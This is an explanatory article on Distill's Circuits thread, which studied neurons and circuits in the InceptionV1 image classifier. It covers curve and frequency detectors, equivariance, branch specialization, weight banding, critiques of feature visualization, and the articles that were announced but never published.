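# Distill's Circuits thread on InceptionV1: what it found, what it never published, and how Anthropic later judged it

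## What the Circuits thread set out to do, and its fullest case: curve detectors

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles that the online journal Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. Chris Olah and a small team at OpenAI led the work, and outsiders could join through an open chat channel. The team studied the individual neurons of InceptionV1, and the connections between them. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. Most research on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, looked instead for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour.

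InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which every layer is a set of neurons. A neuron takes a small window of the previous layer's output, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At position p of the image its activation is

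y(p) = max(0, b + Σ w_c(d) · x_c(p + d)),

where x_c is the output of neuron c in the layer below, d runs over the offsets inside the window, and b is the bias. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, a negative weight that it inhibits it. The same weights apply at every position, so one neuron produces a whole map of activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors, and nobody specifies which intermediate properties the neurons should detect.

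The network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine one at a time. The team began with "early vision", the first five layers and their 1,056 neurons, where every circuit is only a few steps from the pixels. The fourth and fifth layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, matter most here.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the thread with three claims that it called speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, each of them a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of its neurons, often just a single neuron). The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and read as algorithms. The third, which it named universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper had only anecdotal evidence for universality, such as curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a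 ResNet. It also acknowledged an obstacle to the first claim, which is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

Interpretability had no agreed standard of evidence at the time. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, while Olah and colleagues wanted to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making falsifiable claims about it. Such claims are hard even to state for a whole network but manageable for a circuit of a dozen features, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The slides for Olah's talk *An Introduction to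 Circuits in CNNs* give an example in which the network misclassified animals facing right after the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads with necks. This approach covers only small parts of a network, and they could only hope that statements about circuits would eventually add up to statements about a model.

### The ten neurons and what they respond to

The thread's most thorough test of these ideas concerns ten neurons in mixed3b. Each fires for curved lines or boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds to a different orientation. Curves suited the test because they are only a small step beyond the edges detected in the first layer, and almost nobody disputes that those edge detectors exist. Researchers can also generate artificial curves easily and follow every connection from mixed3b back to the image. Nick Cammarata did much of the work, which the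 team split into an article on the neurons' behaviour, one on their circuit and a third, comparing models, that never appeared.

Calling a neuron a curve detector implies several claims, which the team tested separately. Curves themselves must cause the neuron to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them. It must fire for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must not also detect something unrelated. Its neighbours must detect curves at other angles.

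To show causation, they first used feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the chosen neuron fire more. For the curve neurons it always produced curves, even when the team added a term to the optimization that rewarded varied images. Olah and colleagues argued that this establishes a causal link, since every mark in the final picture is there because it raised the activation. They also acknowledged that an image that maximally activates a neuron may not be representative of the photographs that activate it moderately, and that a neuron could respond weakly to a second kind of stimulus.

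So they turned to photographs, concentrating on one neuron, 3b:379. Before the ReLU its activation averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sampled a fixed number of image crops from each band of 100 activation units, then labelled them by hand, more than 800 in all, without seeing the activations. The four labels were a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve (too flat, interrupted by an angle or slightly turned), an unrelated image, and an opposing curve more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated well by activation, with strong activations for good curves, weak ones for flawed curves, and the most negative values for opposing curves.

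The weak activations are harder to interpret. Strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation level occurs, and most of the images Cammarata labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and declined to publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's mistakes. Instead, they weighted each activation level by its size, so that a level a occurring with probability p(a) contributes a · p(a) to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

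That 55% is a modest majority, and it comes from one neuron and one labeller, who was also an author. The team attributed the remaining 45% to mislabelled images and misfires on noisy ones. They had some evidence for the mislabelling. Before the ReLU, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a, so each earlier neuron's contribution is its activation times its weight. When the team visualized these contributions, they found faint curves in many supposedly unrelated images, which Cammarata had missed after hours of looking at arcs. The same technique helps address the suspicion that 3b:379 detects clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that activate it most. In those photographs, the visualized contributions trace the rim of the dial, which suggests that the neuron is responding to the curve.

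Photographs of clear curves are rare and come without measurements, so the team also drew curves of varying radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this with angles. A neuron responded when one arm of the angle lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, more when both arms roughly fitted the curve, and more still as the team rounded the corner into an arc, so the neurons respond most strongly to curves and more weakly to shapes that partly match them.

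To test the family as a whole, the team took photographs that excited one curve neuron and rotated them. As that neuron's bell-shaped response fell, the neuron with the next orientation began to fire. The family does not cover the circle quite evenly, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team attributed these gaps partly to separate neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later examined the gaps with sparse autoencoders.

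The drawings also showed that tiny changes in radius or angle, barely visible to a person, moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the network's second layer. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of how these neurons respond to large differences between images, but not to very small ones. The team also could not explain "combing", a mild preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. They had several hypotheses but did not favour any of them.

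The team had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They did not think this made the larger project impractical, because they had learned the basics at a glance from a feature visualization and a page of photographs. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in early vision. But the team had spent only a few minutes on many neurons in those layers, and the evidence for the ten curve detectors does little to show how reliable such quick readings are.

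### How the curves arise from earlier neurons

Behaviour alone does not show how the network computes the response. The layer below, mixed3a, contains less selective early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each early detector to each curve detector in mixed3b, and researchers can view each grid as a small image.

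Olah and colleagues found that when an early and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. At any point along that arc, the early detector excites the later one if it detects a piece of curve tangent to the arc. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a piece of opposing curve anywhere along it lowers the later detector's total. When the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the early detector fits better.

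A full arc in the right orientation adds positive terms along its whole length, and together these can raise the total above zero. A short fragment adds only a few. An opposing arc lowers the total further, and the ReLU sets the negative result to zero. This agrees with the results on photographs, where opposing curves produced the most negative values, and it would also explain why mixed3b lacks the weak 180-degree response found one layer earlier. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve detector, an instance of a symmetry that the thread called equivariance.

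Line detectors contribute alongside the early curves, and both trace back through simpler lines to the first layer's edge filters. The drawings leave out that each 5×5 grid is the product of two sets of weights with a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of a long tail of smaller weights.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) objected to omissions of this kind in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. Their example was the thread's car detector, which Olah's team had drawn as a combination of windows, wheels and car bodies. They pointed out that a diagram with three connections ignores all the others, and asked what justifies the choice and how much of the neuron's activity would survive without the rest. To test this more generally, they scored every grid of weights beneath a chosen neuron by its estimated effect on that neuron, deleted the low scorers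 without any retraining, and correlated the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated this for 60 neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. Sparse circuits approximated many neurons well, which supports the thread's general picture. But some neurons could be pruned much more than others before their activations changed substantially, so a small diagram needs its own measurement before anyone takes it as a full account.

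### The network with hand-set weights

In a more demanding test than pruning, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the curve detector circuit from scratch. Olah made the first version and Cammarata extended it. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. It was a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for writing a program from an understanding of what the original does, without copying its code. The team then showed synthetic curves of many radii and orientations to both sets of neurons, and the artificial ones approximated the responses of the natural ones.

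This is strong evidence that the explanation is sufficient. The natural circuit has around 50,000 parameters. If the researchers had merely read a pattern of tangents and opposing curves into them, a short program based on that pattern would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors five layers up. The result also meets the standard *Zoom In* set, because the attempt could have failed.

It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does this and nothing else. Two different mechanisms can agree on line drawings, and drawings that vary in radius and orientation test the properties that the authors had designed for. Photographs add colour, texture and clutter, and the copy lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures. Some of the small, unexplained weights may well supply that robustness. If so, the hand-set network captures the core of the algorithm but misses part of what makes it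 useful on real images.

A more direct test is to replace the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and see how well it still classifies. Neel Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems for the field, that the team had done this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda, who specialises in language models, gave no figure, and he lists as open questions how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover and whether they can handle colour. He also suggests applying causal scrubbing to the curve circuit. In that method, the researcher replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant with one from another input, and checks whether the behaviour persists. This would test whether the trained network relies on anything outside the explanation, which a reimplementation leaves open.

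### How far to trust feature visualization

The thread used feature visualization throughout, both as evidence about neurons and to label them in diagrams. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the most sustained criticism of the method in *Don't trust your eyes*, working partly on InceptionV1 itself.

They began by showing that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. The added circuit passes on the signal of, say, a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut detector when it is synthetic. The resulting unit responds to feathers in every practical use, yet its visualization shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to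 68.7%. Nobody had tampered with the copy of InceptionV1 that OpenAI studied, so this proves only that a visualization can differ from what a neuron ordinarily responds to.

Geirhos and colleagues' test of the unmodified network is more relevant to the thread. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1, and the score rose only in the last third.

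They also proved a general result about predicting a neuron's activation on other inputs from only its highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. For any prediction method, there is a function with the same extremes on which the method's worst error is at least half the neuron's range, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions known to be monotonic. But the result only concerns what can be guaranteed from the extremes alone, and Cammarata's team also had the weights and activations on thousands of photographs.

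It is uncertain how much of this applies to the curve detectors. The similarity test covered only visualizations of the last layer, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one class. An image optimized for one of those units can activate it by a strange route through the whole depth of the network, while a neuron in mixed3b has only four layers beneath it. Even so, without a test we can't assume that the shorter route is the one natural images take. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) confirmed that conventional visualizations drive neurons through different circuits from natural images. It also offered a remedy, showing that images optimized from a photograph instead of noise drive neurons through the same circuits as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues advised researchers to use feature visualization for exploring, not confirming, and to combine it with other methods,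 as Olah's team had also recommended.

Most of the evidence for the curve detectors does not depend on feature visualization. The tests with hand-labelled photographs, drawn curves and angles, and rotated images all recorded the neuron's response to pictures that were not made by optimization. Comparing the hand-set network with the original doesn't require optimized images either. The argument that accounts for the 45% is weaker without feature visualization, because the pictures that revealed faint curves in "unrelated" images were feature visualizations, although the contributions they showed were calculated by plain arithmetic.

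The arguments based on reading an algorithm off the weights fall in between. Interpreting a weight requires knowing what the neurons at both ends detect, and the thread's diagrams identify neurons by their visualizations. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared these pictures to variable names in a computer program, suggestive but not decisive, and said that a doubter could trace any neuron back through the weights as far as the input. This is practical for the curve detectors, because the first layer's weights act directly on pixels and need no interpretation, and mixed3b is only four layers further on. Tracing is much harder for the thread's remaining argument, that later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, because those neurons are further from the pixels and identifying them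 takes the same laborious work again.

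## Other published findings: frequency detectors, rotated copies, branches and banded weights

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described a family of neurons that had surprised the team. It addressed the worry that the thread's methods might work only on features people expected, and so miss much of what a network does. Curve detectors were a feature anyone might have expected in an image classifier, and neuroscientists had already found such neurons in animals.

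### High-low frequency detectors

The frequency detectors are a family of fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. Each fires when one side of its window has fine, dense detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or changes slowly (low spatial frequency). The photographs that excite these neurons the most often show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons can also fire where the texture changes but no object ends, so they don't detect only object boundaries.

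The team drew images with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. For photographs, Schubert and colleagues relied on the strongest activations. They did not repeat Cammarata's hand-labelling across all activation levels, so less is known about what makes these neurons fire weakly.

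A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a contrast in a particular direction, or it could place detectors of fine and coarse texture, which have no direction of their own, side by side. To find out which, the team factorized the weights. Let w_nc(d) be the weight from neuron c in the layer below to detector n at offset d. They approximated all of these weights together as

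w_nc(d) ≈ h_c · s_n(d) + l_c · t_n(d),

where the numbers h_c and l_c cannot be negative and are the same for every detector, while s_n and t_n are small maps, specific to each detector, that can contain both signs. This is a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), "one-sided" because only one factor in each product has to be non-negative. It condenses the whole layer below into two signals, H = Σ h_c · x_c and L = Σ l_c · x_c.

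Nothing in the factorization refers to frequency. Yet when the team tested the two signals on drawn patterns, H responded to fine patterns and L to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two maps were also close to mirror images in sign, with t_n negative wherever s_n was positive. If they were exact opposites, the input to a detector at position p would be

b + Σ s_n(d) · [H(p + d) − L(p + d)],

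which is large when fine texture fills the positive side of the map and coarse texture fills the negative side. Rotating the map gives the next detector in the family.

InceptionV1 may make this result look cleaner than it would otherwise be. Between the two layers, the network passes its signals through a bottleneck of a few intermediate neurons, which is already a kind of factorization. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged this and found similar components in networks without the bottleneck. They also found a neuron that fits the scheme less well. It detects texture contrast and already has a direction, but it seems to contribute as if it simply detected fine texture.

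High-low frequency detectors mainly help neurons in mixed3b detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the largest total weights from these detectors, eight take part in boundary detection. These eight generally respond regardless of which side has the finer pattern. A vertical boundary detector, for example, receives strong excitation from frequency changes across a vertical line in either direction, and combines it with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Inhibition can also help a neuron detect that a region continues without a break.

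Schubert and colleagues found matching families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The families' depth, measured as the layer's index divided by the number of layers, was 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% in InceptionV4, the same as in InceptionV1. An AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had candidates for three orientations. The evidence for these networks is more limited than for InceptionV1, since it consists of feature visualizations and factorized weights, without the drawn test images.

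### A parallel in the mouse brain

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculated that artificial networks might reveal features that biologists would later discover in brains. They wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Five years after the article on these detectors, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

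They recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice viewing 5,100 ImageNet photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network for a kind of feature visualization. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but kept the predicted response at 85% or more of the response to the best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of their response to the best image.

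For many neurons, the 20 images shared a two-part structure. The neuron responded to a certain texture in one part of its visual field, however the researchers shifted it, but required one fixed pattern in the other part. Of 1,200 neurons, about 77% responded most strongly to higher frequencies on the texture side than on the fixed side, and about 5% showed the opposite pattern.

Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds with one striped pattern and the backgrounds with another, and used the predictive network to find which of millions of such images would activate each neuron most. For 99% of neurons, that image contained an outline. Chance alone would give 75%, because three of the four kinds of image had outlines, but simulated neurons of the classical types mostly responded best to plain stripes. The two patterns differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in orientation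 for 22%, and in both for 38%.

Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The match is inexact because the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron needs a particular pattern, whereas the L signal in InceptionV1 responds to coarse patterns in general. They ran the test with striped birds only on the predictive network, which is itself a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. In the abstract of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems, but they left this claim out of the published abstract. Even so, a mouse brain differs from InceptionV1 far more than another image classifier does, so the resemblance is better evidence for universality than a resemblance in another classifier would be,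 though it concerns only one family of features in one species.

### Rotated copies and the circuits between them

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both come as rotated copies of one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described this as a general pattern and borrowed a definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in a group,

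f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Convolutional networks are designed to have this property for shifts, so moving an image moves the map of activations by the same amount.

For the ten curve detectors, x is an image around some position and f(x) is the list of ten activations, (curve₁(x), …, curve₁₀(x)). If the detectors were evenly spaced, g could be a rotation by 36 degrees. On the left of the equation, g rotates the image, and on the right it moves each activation to the next place in the list. A curve that excited the third detector now excites the fourth, and ten rotations return the image and the list to where they started. The real detectors are unevenly spaced, so the equation holds only approximately.

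Other families vary in scale, usually across several layers, or in hue. Rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers, while mirror images become more common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. Olah and colleagues also included pairs that do not fit the group-theoretic definition well, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs.

Copies of a feature imply a regularity in the weights, which takes a different form depending on whether the input neurons, the output neurons or both come in transformed copies:

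- In an *invariant to equivariant* circuit, only the outputs do. The high-low frequency detectors are an example. All of them receive the same two signals, neither of which has a direction, and the pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next.
- An *equivariant to invariant* circuit reverses this. Several detectors of a green-purple contrast, each with its own orientation, feed one neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple. The weights again rotate, now from one input to the next, so that the neuron responds whatever the orientation of the contrast.
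- In an *equivariant to equivariant* circuit, both ends vary and the weight depends on the relation between them. Among detectors of coloured spots, a neuron excites the one for the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those for slightly different hues and has almost no effect on those for very different hues. The circuit from early to later curve detectors is of this type too.

Olah and colleagues summarized the regularity as W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), meaning that the weight between two neurons equals the weight between their copies under the same transformation T. This saves a great deal of work, because someone who understands one member of a family largely understands the others. However, a researcher who relies on this shortcut may overlook an exception in one copy's wiring. For the article, the team picked neurons with unusually clean weights, including four curve detectors exactly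 a quarter-turn apart, so the examples show the pattern at its clearest.

Some researchers deliberately build such symmetries into networks, and the team did this to test its understanding. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be insensitive to rotation. In its mixed3b layer they found counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and the direction of fur. Olah and colleagues considered this a successful and non-trivial prediction. The design guaranteed the 16 copies, so only the kinds of features that formed count as evidence. That evidence is limited because the team had not tuned the network and described its test accuracy as "abysmal". A well-trained network of the same design might use different features.

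### Branches that specialize

Equivariance concerns families of similar neurons, while *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) looked for a larger structure, comparable to an organ or a brain region. Many networks contain branches, parallel sequences of layers that cannot use one another's results until their outputs join again. InceptionV1 has nine blocks of four branches each. AlexNet's designers had split its first two layers in half to train them on two graphics processors, and noticed that one half learned black-and-white edge filters and the other half learned colour detectors.

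Voss and colleagues found clearer cases deeper in InceptionV1. One branch of mixed3a contains 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, including all nine that detect a contrast between black-and-white and coloured areas. In mixed3b, the corresponding branch has 96 of 480 neurons, including all 30 that the team classed as related to curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. If every neuron had the same chance of landing anywhere in its layer, independently of the others, the probabilities of these arrangements would be

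(32/256)⁹ = (1/8)⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ and (96/480)³⁰ = (1/5)³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹.

The formula allows two neurons to occupy the same place. Without that simplification, the first probability falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A more serious concern is that the team chose the categories and branches after seeing the neurons, which makes a striking coincidence easier to find. But even if there were a thousand equally striking combinations to choose from, the first probability would remain below one in 100,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The assumption of independence matters more for interpreting the result, because whatever causes one curve detector to form in a branch will probably cause the others to form there too, and the calculation doesn't show what that cause is.

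One possible explanation is window size. Both branches use 5×5 convolutions, while their neighbours use 3×3 or 1×1, and a larger window might suit curves better. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with similar features at the same scale. If window size alone explained the grouping, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour contrasts, but neither does. Window size could still contribute. AlexNet is a cleaner comparison because its two halves have the same design. Its split between colour and black-and-white reappeared when the team retrained the network, and also appeared when they divided the first layers of other architectures or trained on the Places dataset.

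The team's explanation is a feedback loop during training. Once the early part of a branch happens to contain some useful curve fragments, building curves in the later part improves the network more, which in turn makes better fragments more useful. They also suspected that branches reveal a division that also exists in ordinary layers. To check this, they took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, so that only the strength of each connection counted. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main ways neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places.

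The next largest seemed to be frequency, so the team predicted that a layer with more branches would also divide by frequency. They trained a small network whose first layer had four branches. One branch learned high-frequency black-and-white features, another learned mid-frequency features that were mostly black-and-white, and the other two learned mid- and low-frequency colour features. This agrees with the prediction, but like the decomposition, it covers only the start of a network. In AlexNet's later layers, the team saw dozens of small clusters that they could not confidently distinguish from noise.

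Distill published the article with a comment by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They compared the branches to the brain's two main visual pathways, the ventral, which identifies objects, and the dorsal, which locates them. The neurons in both pathways have similar local circuitry. Nolan and Hawes wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions to become specialized. Because the networks specialized without such instructions, they suggested that the crucial step in development may be whatever first separates the pathways. This reading fits AlexNet better than InceptionV1, whose branches differ in design. Nolan and Hawes also proposed damaging particular units in a branched network to model diseases such as Alzheimer's, which disrupts specific populations of neurons early on, but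 they stressed that such networks differ from brains in major ways.

### Banded weights in the last layer

The thread's final article, *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021), began with an apparent bug. Ludwig Schubert noticed that the weights of the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes, unlike weights elsewhere in the network. The stripes appear with the one-sided factorization described above, which *Visualizing Weights*, another article in the thread, presents as a way to survey many neurons at a glance. *Weight Banding* found the stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

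A horizontal stripe means the weight hardly changes from left to right but changes a lot from top to bottom, so the neuron is sensitive to the relative height of its inputs. Petrov and colleagues traced this to global average pooling. Many networks average each neuron's map of activations over all positions before the final classification, which discards information about where in the image each feature appeared. AlexNet has no such step, so its final layers can treat each position differently. The team hypothesized that banded weights record vertical position before pooling erases it.

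They tested this on a simplified network of six groups of convolutions followed by global average pooling, which reliably developed bands. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical. This rules out a programming error and shows that the bands depend on something in the photographs, where up and down differ more consistently than left and right. The bands disappeared when the team removed the pooling, but this also gave the last layer 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

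In a third experiment, the team averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position and should make the bands unnecessary. The bands vanished from the last convolutional layer but, to the team's surprise, appeared clearly in the one before it. The team then repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling on InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotation turned the bands in all three, but VGG19 kept its bands without the pooling. Global average pooling therefore clearly influences banding but cannot be its only cause.

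This was one of the few places where the thread used experiments to link a design decision to a structure in the trained weights. But Petrov and colleagues could not say whether banding helps or harms a network, and they had no advice for designers. They also doubted that interpretability had yet led to any significantly better architecture, and they took this lack as a sign of serious limitations in their own work.

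### How strong the case for universality was

Whether universality holds affects how useful these findings are outside InceptionV1. If it holds, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues called a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to choose a few important models and start again whenever those changed. According to *Zoom In*, proving universality would require characterizing several features carefully, showing that the same ones form in many models, and then showing that the same weights connect them across several layers. Finding correlated neurons in two networks would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would correlate strongly despite being different features.

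By April 2021 the high-low frequency detectors had come closest to this standard. The team had found both the detectors and the two components that build them in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, so part of the circuit recurred along with the feature. Olah and colleagues reported at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images, but they had not compared the models systematically. The split between colour and black-and-white recurred across architectures and datasets, but the team called its evidence for other recurring branches anecdotal. Weight banding recurs partly because popular networks share a design choice, and AlexNet, which is designed differently, has a different structure.

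So the case was reasonably good for a few simple features in the early layers of convolutional networks trained on photographs. It was much weaker for later features such as dog heads and cars. None of these articles measured how often a feature found in one network fails to appear in another.

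## The articles that never appeared, and why the thread stopped

The team had planned an article comparing curve detectors across models, which might have supplied some of this evidence. It is one of several articles the team announced that are not among the nine Distill published.

| Published | Subject | First author |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | Introduction and three claims | Olah |
| April 2020 | Overview of early vision | Olah |
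| June 2020 | Curve detectors: behaviour | Cammarata |
| 8 December 2020 | Equivariance | Olah |
| 27 January 2021 | High-low frequency detectors | Schubert |
| 30 January 2021 | Curve detectors: circuit | Cammarata |
| 4 February 2021 | Methods for visualizing weights | Voss |
| 5 April 2021 | Branch specialization | Voss |
| 8 April 2021 | Weight banding | Petrov |

Nearly six months passed between the third article and the fourth, and then six came out in four months.

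### An open thread with a small group of authors

Distill set up the thread as an experiment in publishing. Its editors thought this research naturally suited short papers, each on one circuit or one small family of features, which is an unusually narrow subject in machine learning. A thread would collect these papers and comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and would keep growing. The editors compared it to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays, and admitted that it might be terrible. They planned to try two threads before deciding what to do with the format.

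Anyone could propose an article in the #circuits channel of Distill's Slack. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and if they disagreed, an editor not involved in the work would decide. Newcomers could ask for a small project. In slides for CVPR 2020, a computer vision conference, Olah reported that the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and that about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. By the end of January 2021, when *Curve Circuits* came out, the channel had more than 600 members.

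Few members of the open channel became authors. Distill credits nine people for the thread as a whole, and seven of those (Cammarata, Carter, Goh, Olah, Petrov, Schubert and Voss) had been at OpenAI for at least part of the work. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, joined for *Visualizing Weights* and wrote a version of its code in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Other members of the channel read drafts and suggested improvements, but the OpenAI team wrote nearly everything that came out of the discussion.

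Almost none of the critical commentary appeared. The only expert comment, by Nolan and Hawes on *Branch Specialization*, came nearly 13 months after the thread began. It was more enthusiastic than critical, and Nolan had already given the authors remarks on a draft. No sceptic of the thread's claims about meaningful neurons published a reply in it, although Olah and colleagues had described the research community as divided on that point.

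### Promises kept, and a missing comparison

The team published much of what it had announced at the start. *Zoom In* promised detailed articles on how curve detectors behave and how the network builds them, a discussion of equivariant circuits, and an account of how boundary detectors use high-low frequency detectors. All of these had appeared by the end of January 2021.

To be convincing, the third curve article would have had to repeat the tests with drawn and rotated curves in each network, and then trace the weights. Without it, curve detectors had weaker evidence for universality than high-low frequency detectors, even though the thread studied curve detectors most thoroughly.

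### The dog-head circuit

Olah and colleagues also sketched a circuit that recognizes dogs' heads, and planned a later article to analyse it in depth and test their explanation by editing the weights. This circuit detects an object and lies deeper in the network than the curve detectors, so a full study would have shown whether the thread's methods still worked there.

ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, so InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to telling them apart. Its circuit for detecting dog heads spans four layers. For three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. The pathways then excite the same neurons, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning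 over cases".

A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the strength of the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway excites its own next neuron with weight a and inhibits the other's with weight b, the next pair of activations is

L′ = max(0, a·L − b·R) and R′ = max(0, a·R − b·L),

and a neuron that combines them computes D = L′ + R′. If only one direction is present, with strength 1, then D = a. If both are present with strength 1, and b is smaller than a, then D = 2(a − b). This is less than a whenever b is more than half of a, so strong inhibition makes the combined neuron respond less to both directions together than to either alone. That resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and Olah and colleagues noted that the real circuit has some properties of this kind.

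The real weights also depend on position, which the simplified version leaves out. Neurons for a head with a neck, for example, respond to the head only on the side where it should be. When the pathways combine, the regions where they excite the final neuron extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point.

The team was surprised that training had produced such an elaborate circuit, since the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of their arrangement. Eyes, snouts and other parts also influence the later head detectors more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways.

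The promised article never appeared, although the thread covered parts of its subject. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues showed the last step of the circuit, where the weights from the left-facing and right-facing detectors are mirror images. The only published edit is in Olah's CVPR slides, where removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks led the network to misclassify animals facing right.

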